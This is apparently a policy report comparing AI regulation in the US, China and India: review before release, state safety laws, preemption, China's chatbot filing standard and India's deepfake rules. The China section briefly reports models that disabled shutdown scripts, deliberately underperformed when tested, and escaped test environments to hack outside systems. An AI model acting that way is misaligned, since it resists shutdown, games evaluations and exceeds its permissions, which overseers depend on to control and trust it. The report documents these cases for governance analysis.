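The Center for American Progress argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, although no single one does: the government sets a secret standard, helps to choose who gets a model early, and has removed one company's products from the market after failing to win its co-operation. OpenAI could have refused the request of 26 June, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Transformer reached much the same conclusion within days of the directive, calling the result the "worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the model was already in use.

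Both critics object to one person holding a veto in secret, particularly this president, rather than to a government veto as such. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic itself had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic since February over military uses of its models, and the administration had tried to designate the company a "supply chain risk", so it is hard to tell whether officials feared Fable or wanted to punish Anthropic. The think tank also imagines a president naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart, with no public record of either decision.

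The administration says the framework is voluntary. The text of the order supports this, including the disclaimer in section 3(c). The order opens by arguing that American companies lead because the government refuses to stifle them with "overly burdensome regulation", and that officials can get the security they need by working with industry. The events of June can also support a narrower reading. The directive responded to a particular reported weakness, the official quoted by Axios described the lockdown as temporary, and access returned in under three weeks. GPT-5.6 reached the public about a fortnight late, and its developer agreed to the delay.

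That defence works for the order as written but much less well for what followed it. If a company cannot safely refuse a request, its agreement is little evidence that it acted voluntarily. Even so, the arrangement falls short of licensing. A drug company that applies for a licence knows what evidence the regulator wants and can appeal if it loses, whereas the US government can intervene with AI developers when it sees fit, under criteria they may not have read. Both known cases happened within a month, soon after a sudden jump in AI models' hacking ability. They show that the government can stop a release, but they are too few to show how often it will.

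De Mooy thinks review before release is reasonable and proposes a way to make it fair. The government has long published the encryption strength or processor speed at which export rules apply, while keeping its assessment methods secret. It could do the same for AI by naming the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review. If the 30 days ran out, the developer would be free to release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and gave their reasons. A developer would get a written explanation and could appeal to another authority. The public would learn each year how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. De Mooy also wants published criteria for early access, which roughly 100 organisations had in August.

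### The state laws

American developers' binding duties come from the states. California tried first with S.B. 1047, which would have placed obligations on developers, computing providers and auditors, and required developers to be able to shut a dangerous model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong industry opposition. A year later he signed S.B. 53, a lighter law by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025, and Illinois approved S.B. 315 in 2026. Michigan and Massachusetts were considering similar bills in June.

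CSIS found that all of these bills require a developer to write a safety framework, publish it (with sensitive parts removed if necessary), assess its model's dangerous capabilities, and take measures to reduce the risk. The bills address extreme harms, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most also cover loss of control over AI.

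The laws differ on how anyone would find out that a company had broken its commitments. Unlike RAISE, S.B. 53 protects whistleblowers. It also varies its deadlines for incident reports by severity, while RAISE sets a single 72-hour limit. Early versions of RAISE required an outside evaluation of the developer's models, but legislators removed that requirement after fierce opposition. The final texts of both laws only require a developer to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator, whereas Illinois kept its requirement for an outside evaluation.

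Much of this requires companies to do what the largest already did. CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals failed and the modest ones, which follow industry practice, became law. The main gain is that a published framework becomes legally binding, so a company cannot quietly abandon it when a rival gets ahead. No state gained a power like the one the federal government used on 12 June.

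### Washington's attempts to override them

The administration wants one national rule, preferably a light one, in place of many state rules. A developer usually trains a single model for the whole country, so fifty different sets of duties could be costly, and the strictest large state could end up setting policy for all the others. Congress can pass a statute that replaces state law with federal law, which is called preemption. It has so far declined, and the administration has tried several other routes.

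In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate voted it down 99 to 1. Senator Markey's office cited that vote in a letter urging Democrats to oppose a later attempt to attach the ban to the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which required the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

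On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, also sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would displace state laws such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted, even though Congress had never said so. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no such authority. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, had already said of Trump's order that a president cannot "eliminate" state laws. The order, the recommendations and the FTC's statement are not statutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). At the end of November, the publication was still asking whether a court would rule on the administration's theories before Congress acted.

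However, legal pressure can change a state law without a court ruling. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 act. The state rewrote the law before any court decided the cases, and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law relies mainly on notices, and EPIC complained that it removed many important safety and testing requirements.

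### The bills in Congress

Support for a federal law grew in both parties in 2026. On 4 June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would establish CAISI in law, authorise $100 million a year for it and let it pay technical experts more than normal civil service rates. It would also override certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that, as written, its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. The White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

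On 23 July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill drawn from that draft, the FRONTIER Act. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Biden's order, and places more duties on larger developers. The table is based on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers in each row must also meet the duties in the rows above.

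| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks; report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register with the Commerce Department; undergo a yearly independent audit |
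| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years | Give a licensed outside verifier continuing access to its records and risk assessments |

The verifier would judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk far enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. This standard is an attempt to define acceptable risk, and the British committee found no such definition in the UK's framework. But the verifier would still have to weigh benefits such as a new medical tool against a small chance of mass death.

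A verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's release, its development or the company's internal use of it. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made new findings. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

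If this bill had been law in June, the Commerce Department could still have acted against Fable, and a provisional order could have covered the full 19-day shutdown. But the secretary would have had to conclude that a jailbroken Fable created an imminent risk of catastrophe, state the conditions for lifting the ban, and normally give Anthropic a chance to fix the fault first. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. A future administration could not use export controls for that purpose, although it might try to justify them on other grounds.

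The Republican leader John Thune, the Republican committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate version that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. This account comes from a Reuters report, relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), that relies mainly on two Senate aides and two other unnamed people. Under the draft, the government could block certain unsafe models, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state laws. In mid-September the senators had not published a text and were still arguing over who would run the tests.

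State law remains the hardest part of any deal. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the bill targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. It would not affect general laws, protections for children, or rules for businesses that use AI.

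Democrats won the House in the November elections and will control it from January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must start again. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it were more protective than the federal one and give way if it were weaker. This would nearly reverse the administration's plan for a light national standard, since Washington would set a minimum and California could go further. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which law is more protective. New York's act, which sets a 72-hour limit on incident reports but does not require an outside audit, could easily be stronger than a federal law on one point and weaker on another. A court would then have to choose whether to compare the two laws clause by clause or as a whole.

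## China's approach: binding rules for AI services

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, writes most of China's AI rules, usually with other ministries. The rules bind companies across the mainland, and China has no equivalent of the US dispute over whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI. Since 2022 the CAC has regulated one kind of AI service at a time. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must test it against a long list of forbidden content and show the CAC the results before launch. Dangerous abilities such as hacking come up mainly in voluntary official guidance.

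### A measure for each kind of service

The first measure took effect in March 2022 and covers recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which videos, news stories or goods a person sees. Companies must let users turn personalised recommendations off and may not use people's habits to charge them unfairly different prices. If a service could sway public opinion, its provider must also give the CAC details of the algorithm.

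The second, from January 2023, covers "deep synthesis", the official Chinese term for making or altering text, images, sound and video with AI. Providers must check their users' identities and label content that could mislead the public. Providers of tools that edit faces or voices must tell users to get the consent of the person they are imitating.

The Interim Measures for generative AI services followed in August 2023. They make providers responsible for what their models produce and require training data to come from lawful sources. Under Article 17, a service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator. This duty begins only when a company offers the service to the public, even if the company has had a highly capable model for months.

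China's labelling rules came into force on 1 September 2025 and apply to social networks as well as AI companies. If someone generates a video of a flood and posts it online, the company that runs the generator must put a visible notice on the video and a hidden label in its metadata, the descriptive data stored in the file. The social network must check for the hidden label and, if it finds one, tell viewers that AI made the video. If the label is missing but the user says they used AI, the network marks the video as possibly generated. If the network finds only technical traces of AI, it marks the video as suspected of being generated. This last category is important because filming a screen produces a copy without the hidden label, but it depends on how well each network can detect synthetic video.

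A technical standard, GB 45438-2025, sets the format of the labels. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance firm, lists it as the only mandatory one of four generative AI standards that took effect in 2025. Regulators have begun to punish breaches. Labelling drove stricter enforcement in 2026, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC sanctioned the video editor Jianying and the image and video generator Jimeng AI. ByteDance, which created TikTok, owns both.

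Regulators issued all of these rules, but since 1 January 2026 the Cybersecurity Law, a statute of the national legislature, has also contained an article on AI. Article 20 commits the state to supporting research on AI theory and algorithms, building up training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It sets no test and puts no specific new duty on developers, so its main effect is to give regulators a firmer legal basis for future action.

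China still has no general AI law. In November 2026, officials spoke of legislation that would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, but gave no timetable, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports.

### Taking a chatbot through filing

Article 17 does not specify what a security assessment should contain. In February 2024, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), which gave companies a list of checks and pass marks. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes it as a supporting document for the 2023 measures. A national standard of the same name, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and kept almost all of the figures. Its drafters included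 companies that must pass its checks, among them Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, as well as universities and a research institute of the police ministry.

The "T" in GB/T marks a standard as recommended, but this one exists to support filing, and regulators refer to it when they judge a service. A company that departs from it has to persuade them that its own methods work equally well.

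Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained a chatbot that writes in Chinese and English, and wants to offer it to the public.

1. The company works out whether it must file. A public chatbot can shape opinion, so it must. If the chatbot ran on another firm's model, the 2024 document would require a model already on file with the regulator. Unfiled foreign models are therefore ruled out.

2. It checks its training data. It samples each source, such as a website or an open dataset, before collecting from it and again afterwards. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", it may not use that source. It filters everything that is left, and it needs people's consent to train on their personal information.

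3. It builds three banks of questions. One has at least 2,000 questions that might draw harmful content out of the model, another has at least 500 that the model should refuse, and the third has at least 500 that it should answer. The company must update the banks every month. It also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords for catching forbidden content, which it updates every week.

4. It tests samples of the data and the model's answers against fixed pass marks.

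5. It writes a report, or hires an outside assessor to do so. Under the 2024 document, the report marks each requirement as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and supplies evidence. When the company assesses itself, its legal representative must sign along with the managers responsible for the safety assessment and for its legal part.

6. It submits the report to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews the application before the national office decides. After launch the company must keep monitoring the service, and it must assess the model again whenever it makes an important update.

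The table lists the pass marks for step 4, which come from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025).

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio, video) | At least 96% acceptable |
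| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

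An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight are classed as violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of individual rights, such as defamation and invasion of privacy. The last two are inaccurate and useless answers, which matter mainly in sensitive services such as medical or financial advice.

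A model can fail 100 of 1,000 risky questions and still pass. This standard is less lax in practice because the test applies to the model's raw output, and the company can then filter out many bad answers before users see them.

The limit on refusals prevents a company from passing simply by training its model to refuse anything to do with politics. The questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and the model may decline no more than 15 out of 300. It has to discuss these subjects while avoiding everything on the list of risks, which pushes developers to teach their models an acceptable account of Chinese politics.

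In practice, filing works much like a licence, because a company covered by the rule cannot lawfully offer its chatbot to the public without it. The 2024 document lets a company admit that it falls short on some point if it explains why and describes its plan to comply. Officials must then decide how much the failure matters. A Chinese start-up can still read the pass marks before it applies, whereas an American one cannot do this with the White House's framework. In a note accompanying its English translation of the 2025 standard, CSET, a Georgetown University centre, questions whether the stricter requirements are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

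### What the frameworks say about weapons and loss of control

None of these pass marks measures whether a model can hack into a bank or help someone make a pathogen. Under the general provisions of the 2024 document, providers were to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI for writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. But TC260 attached no test to that clause, and the 2025 standard has no equivalent in its requirements or its list of risks.

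Chinese officials address these dangers in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which has appeared every September since 2024 and is guidance that carries no penalties. TC260 and China's national computer emergency response centre issued version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, under the CAC's guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on Chinese technology policy, likens the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual. Version 2.0 contains more than 30 measures for the stages of a system's life. During development, for instance, a company should be able to return to an earlier version of a model if the new one goes wrong.

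*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identifies perhaps the most detailed official Chinese acknowledgement that training a modern model gives it knowledge with military uses. It appears in Framework 2.0, which warns that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The framework proposes that developers leave sensitive data in these fields out of training. This would only partly help, because the warning concerns systems that look up outside documents while they answer, and these systems can find material that was left out of training.

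To address loss of control, Framework 2.0 asks for human control at critical stages, so that people make the final decisions, and for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in extreme situations. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a leading state-backed research institute, called the new emphasis a "major leap" and said the core aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control.

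The framework is not binding, but it often indicates which binding rules will follow. Sheehan and Singer compare it to NIST's voluntary risk guidance, but expect China to turn guidance into technical standards and rules much faster. Four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and standards on labelling were in force within a year of the framework's release. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

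Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. The CAC again guided the drafting, and two of its own institutes took part, according to the state news agency Xinhua's announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The new version includes a separate risk framework for AI agents. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of models that deliberately performed worse when they detected that they were being tested. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment and hacked real outside systems to improve their scores, which fits what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026. The preface warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, at a speed and in a direction that people may be unable to foresee or control.

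The framework calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to keep AI under human control at all times. It also proposes regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials with room for mistakes, similar to Britain's proposed AI Growth Lab.

China was still developing other measures at the end of 2026. In July the authorities started building a benchmark for the safety of AI models. Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) lists data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that models make up) among the concerns behind it. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), the government was also turning its principles into rules for agents, under which users would keep the authority to decide what an agent does. The standards that officials announced in November would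 cover a system from development to deployment, and AiSeek links them to the fear that AI could escape human control. If they become binding, they could apply to models not yet offered to the public, which filing does not cover.

### Company pledges and a safety network

Chinese companies have made safety promises too, mostly to a domestic body. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the 2024 Seoul commitments, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* by SCSP (2026), an American think tank concerned with technological competition. Others joined a pledge that the AI Industry Alliance of China co-ordinates. By December 2024, 17 companies had signed it, promising, among other things, to test their models for safety, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about how their systems work.

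Outsiders can check little of this. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results. The Shanghai laboratory has been more open. Its framework uses "yellow lines" as early warnings of danger and "red lines" as limits that developers must not let a model cross. It also promotes the AI-45° Law, which says that safety and ability should advance at the same rate, like a line rising at 45 degrees on a graph. SCSP judges that the researchers and officials who work on such risks have far less influence than the security and industrial ministries.

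China's counterpart to AISI and CAISI is a network of existing institutions known as CnAISDA. It gives foreign institutes a point of contact, but unlike AISI, it is not a single government laboratory with its own testing staff. Geopolitechs expected the world AI co-operation organisation that Beijing was setting up to replace it as China's main voice on AI safety. In October 2025, Sheehan and Singer considered China's system for evaluating frontier risks immature and behind the American one.

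### The Chinese case: development and security together

Chinese officials do not accept that they must choose between developing AI quickly and keeping it safe. Framework 3.0 gives development and security equal weight, calling innovation the "first priority" and the prevention of risk the starting point and end goal of policy. The reasoning is that a country without strong AI of its own is also insecure, because it depends on technology that others can withhold. The framework therefore lists foreign export controls, which can cut off chips and software, among the safety risks of AI.

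Wen Yuheng, who teaches at the China University of Political Science and Law, defends the method in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a Chinese-language interview. Wen says that three frameworks in three years show a policy of small, quick steps, in which the state strengthens or relaxes safeguards according to the risk it finds, rather than seeking a fixed balance between innovation and safety. Wen denies that this holds innovation back, because unsafe innovation does more damage and so is less useful to society. Companies also have reasons to follow guidance that they could legally ignore, since customers will trust them more and regulators can use the framework to assess them.

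On this view the state has to lead, because only the state can both promote and supervise the technology. Article 20 gives it both jobs. The state helps provide the computing power and data that companies need, sets the tests, and can hold back a service that fails them. Articles in party newspapers also connect law with growth. The law professor Zou Zugeng published one in Guangming Daily, the party's paper for intellectuals, and the party journal Qiushi reprinted it. Cowhig (2026) translated it that September in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*.

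Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). This helps to explain their response when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a co-ordinated slowdown that September. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Later that month Xi Jinping said in Washington that AI must stay under human control. Beijing appears to believe that a capable state can control the technology without slowing it down, which would make the two positions compatible.

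It is less certain whether the state can both promote AI and regulate it well. Under its "AI+" programme, the government wants the use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and SCSP notes that local officials have their own reasons to show quick results. An official with an adoption target to meet has little reason to look hard for faults in a popular service. Sheehan and Singer concluded in 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk in both its statements and its actions.

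### Do the tests mainly protect the party?

Critics argue that "safety" in Chinese regulation mainly means the safety of Communist Party rule. This is hard to settle because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. SCSP reasonably asks who would exercise the human control that Xi calls for.

Much in the filing standard supports the critics. The company must write at least 50 test questions for each risk in the first two groups, "socialist core values" and discrimination, but only 20 for each of the others. Those two groups account for 850 of the 1,130 questions assigned to particular risks. The questions that a model should refuse have to cover only these two groups. The keyword list must have at least 200 entries for each risk under "socialist core values" and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but there is no minimum for any other risk, including privacy and copyright.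 Sheehan and Singer, who take the technical work seriously, still describe control of politically sensitive content as the core driver of China's binding AI rules.

The security services have similar priorities. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six categories of AI risk. The first was political security. Chen wrote that hostile forces could use synthetic video and automated accounts to turn people against one another, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could cause unrest. SCSP adds that a Chinese developer usually worries more about breaking content rules, which can threaten its future business, than about a catastrophe that may never happen.

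Despite these numbers, parts of the test are not political. The group headed "socialist core values" includes terrorism and pornography, which many democracies also restrict, and people in democracies also object to chatbots that defame people or discriminate by age. The rules on consent protect ordinary users, as does the requirement that users be able to stop a company from training on what they type, in no more than four clicks if the service uses a menu. Deepfakes of leaders are a political problem in any country, though the Chinese government may want to suppress other content along with them.

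The objection also does not explain why the frameworks discuss models that hide their abilities from testers or switch off their own shutdown scripts. A government concerned only with censorship would have no need to write about these. The passages grew more detailed between 2024 and 2026, as evidence of this behaviour accumulated. Sheehan and Singer considered whether version 2.0 was written for a foreign audience and concluded that it was aimed mainly at Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, partly because the first version had already led to domestic standards. The passages could still be meant partly for foreign readers, since the frameworks come with an English translation.

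The critics are largely right about what China enforces, but Chinese officials also care about other risks, and enforcement could soon cover some of them. Article 17 already requires a security assessment, and TC260 could add a bank of hacking tasks to the standard without a new law. Companies would then have to show that their public chatbots were safe in that respect as well as politically acceptable. The test would still not cover models that a company kept for its own engineers.

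## India's approach: guidelines and rules against misinformation

India, like China, requires labels on synthetic media, but it doesn't require companies to file anything or pass a test before offering a chatbot. Its main binding rules on AI cover realistic fake images, sound and video. For most other risks, the government has relied on existing laws and voluntary guidelines. In October 2026 the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that AI now needed a law, but by early December the government had not published a proposal.

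### Why misinformation came first

Viral falsehoods led to killings in India before generative AI existed. In 2017 and 2018, mobs killed more than two dozen people after rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp. WhatsApp responded by limiting how many chats a user in India could forward a message to.

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then India's junior technology minister, drew a lesson from social media. He argued that governments had let innovation get ahead of regulation, which led to toxicity, misinformation and the use of the internet as a weapon. Indians had already experienced these harms, while other delegates were discussing engineered pathogens and loss of control.

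Within days a video went viral that seemed to show the actor Rashmika Mandanna stepping into a lift. Somebody had put her face on the body of Zara Patel, a British-Indian influencer. Fakes of other film stars followed. The prime minister, Narendra Modi, warned the public about deepfakes and gave as an example a video that appeared to show him performing garba, a Gujarati dance. Fact-checkers found that the man in the video was a lookalike and that it was not a deepfake. Vaishnaw met the large platforms later that month, called deepfakes a new threat to democracy and promised rules.

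On 26 December the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) told platforms to bring their terms of use into line with Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules, which lists what users may not post. In a written answer to parliament the following February, Chandrasekhar (2024) referred to "misinformation which are nothing but deepfakes powered by AI". This conflates misinformation with deepfakes. Much of the false content that circulates in India can be made without AI, such as old footage with a new caption or a real speech with a sentence cut out.

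### What AI did in the 2024 election

About 970 million people could vote in the general election of April to June 2024, and parties used AI openly to reach them. A digital likeness of M. Karunanidhi, a Tamil Nadu leader who died in 2018, praised the leadership of his son, the state's chief minister. Software translated Modi's Hindi speeches into other Indian languages. Wired reported more than 50 million calls with cloned voices in the two months before voting began. Many of these calls used the voice of the voter's local politician, who had paid for the clone.

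There were deceptive fakes too. Videos of the actors Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh, which seemed to show them criticising Modi, drew more than half a million views. But the available counts suggest that such material was a small part of the whole:

- The fact-checking organisation BOOM published 258 fact-checks related to the election, and 12 of them involved AI-generated misinformation.
- Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard, writing in Nature in 2024, studied messages donated by about 500 WhatsApp users in the state of Uttar Pradesh. Of 1,858 messages that had gone viral, fewer than two dozen contained AI-generated content, or about 1%.
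- Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checking partners rated around major elections that year, in India and several other countries.

Simpler methods of spreading misinformation worked well enough. Someone edited a speech by the home minister, Amit Shah, to make him seem to promise an end to quotas for disadvantaged castes and tribes. The edit needed no AI and led to several arrests.

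None of these figures measures how many votes a fake changed. Garimella and Chauchard collected their messages in late 2023, before the campaign, and BOOM could check only what reached it. Cloned audio is also hard to identify, so some fakes probably passed as real. Still, three different methods produced low numbers, and the fear that AI would swamp the election was wrong. The next election may be different, because the tools have improved a great deal since. Private harm was always a stronger reason for deepfake rules than elections were. A faked intimate video can ruin its victim's life even if such videos are too rare to appear in a sample of viral messages.

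### The advisory of March 2024

Shortly before the election, the government briefly demanded something close to a licence for some AI models. In late February a user asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether Modi was a fascist, and Chandrasekhar said the answer broke Indian law. On 1 March MeitY sent platforms an advisory telling them to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering Indian users any AI model that was unreliable or still being tested. They also had to label such a model's answers as possibly wrong and report to the ministry within 15 days on what they had done.

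The demand was almost impossible to meet. Every language model makes mistakes, so every one was arguably "unreliable", and the advisory set no test for reliability. It also did not specify an application form, a fee or a deadline for decisions. Lawyers doubted that the ministry could create a permit system through an advisory, since no statute gave it that power over AI models. Aravind Srinivas, head of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India".

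On 4 March Chandrasekhar said that the advisory was aimed at large platforms and did not apply to start-ups, although its text made no such exception. On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission requirement and the 15-day report but kept the labels for unreliable models. India's only attempt to control which models reached the public had lasted two weeks. A rude answer about the prime minister, rather than evidence of a dangerous ability, had prompted it.

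### The synthetic media rules of 2026

MeitY then returned to regulating content, where it had stronger legal authority. The Information Technology Act of 2000 protects "intermediaries", such as social networks and web hosts, from liability for what their users post if they take the precautions set out in the IT Rules. The government can regulate platforms by adding precautions to these rules, without asking parliament for a new law. A platform that doesn't take the precautions risks losing its protection from liability.

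The ministry published draft rules on synthetic media in October 2025 and final rules on 10 February 2026, which took effect ten days later. According to Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a page on a government information portal, the rules define "synthetically generated information" as audio or visual material that someone has made or altered by computer so that it "appears to be real, authentic or true". It must also show a person or event in a way that viewers are likely to take for the real thing, so the rules don't cover a cartoon of a minister. They also don't cover a false news article written by a chatbot, because text alone does not count.

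The draft, MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), was much broader than the final rules and covered any "information" that someone had created or changed artificially. The Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry body, objected that this would catch harmless uses of AI along with harmful ones, and the ministry narrowed the rules in response. *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026*, a note by the law firm Khaitan & Co, describes the final rules as focused on curbing deepfakes and misinformation on online platforms. The day after the rules came out, ThePrint's *AI-assisted content for educational purpose, clarity exempt from synthetic labelling* reported a government clarification that teaching material, edits for clarity and technical corrections need no label if they do not misrepresent anything.

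The rules apply both to companies whose tools make synthetic media and to platforms that spread it. A company whose service generates video must try to prevent users from making unlawful material, such as sexual images of children, forged documents or deceptive depictions of real people. It must label everything else that meets the definition. CCIA's *India’s 2026 AI- and Content-Related Amendments to IT Rules* (2026), an explainer by a trade association of technology companies, describes the label as a visible or audible notice plus embedded data about the file's origin. The draft rules would have required the notice to cover at least 10% of an image or the first 10% of a sound recording, but the final rules require only that it be prominent.

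Rule 4(1A) places further duties on large social networks, those with more than five million registered users in India. Before publishing content, a network must ask the uploader whether it is synthetic, such as a video with a cloned voice, and check the answer with "reasonable and appropriate" technical measures. If the uploader says it is synthetic, or the check confirms it, the network must add a clear label. China's rules let a platform mark content as "suspected" when the evidence is weak. The Indian rules have no such category, so a network that is unsure must either label the content as synthetic or publish it without a label.

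This video is likely to be unlawful as well as synthetic, so the network would have to remove it quickly after a valid order or complaint, even if it carried a label. The table compares the old and new deadlines, as given in a ministry FAQ reproduced in MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*.

| What the platform receives | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A court order, or a reasoned notice from an authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
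| A complaint about nudity, sexual content, impersonation or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Certain other complaints that ask for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |

The two-hour limit is far shorter than the 48 hours in the American TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Indian deadlines also cover content made without AI. An official can use the three-hour rule against a genuine photograph or a written post if the notice gives a legal reason. The deadlines were not in the October draft, so companies and the public had no chance to comment on them.

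### Can platforms comply, and should they?

The technical objection is that platforms cannot reliably do what Rule 4(1A) requires. Detection software misses some AI-generated content and flags some genuine content, and embedded data is as easy to lose as China's hidden labels. A person who runs an open-weight model at home may never add a label. The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, written by a committee of government experts and published by MeitY in November 2025, accept part of this objection. They support watermarks and similar tools but warn that malicious users could get round them and that tracing content could threaten privacy. The rules allow for the problem by requiring only "reasonable" measures, but how much that word protects a platform will be unclear until a court interprets it.

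Companies also complained about having ten days to prepare. On 25 February the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, told platforms at a closed meeting that the October draft had made the government's intentions clear and that they should have started work then. MediaNama (2026), an Indian publication on technology policy, filed a right to information request asking whether the ministry had ever told platforms to start early. Krishnan's point was fair for labels, which were in the draft in some form, but not for the deadlines, which were not in it. Even on labels, companies that followed the draft would have designed them to cover 10% of the screen, which the final rules did not require.

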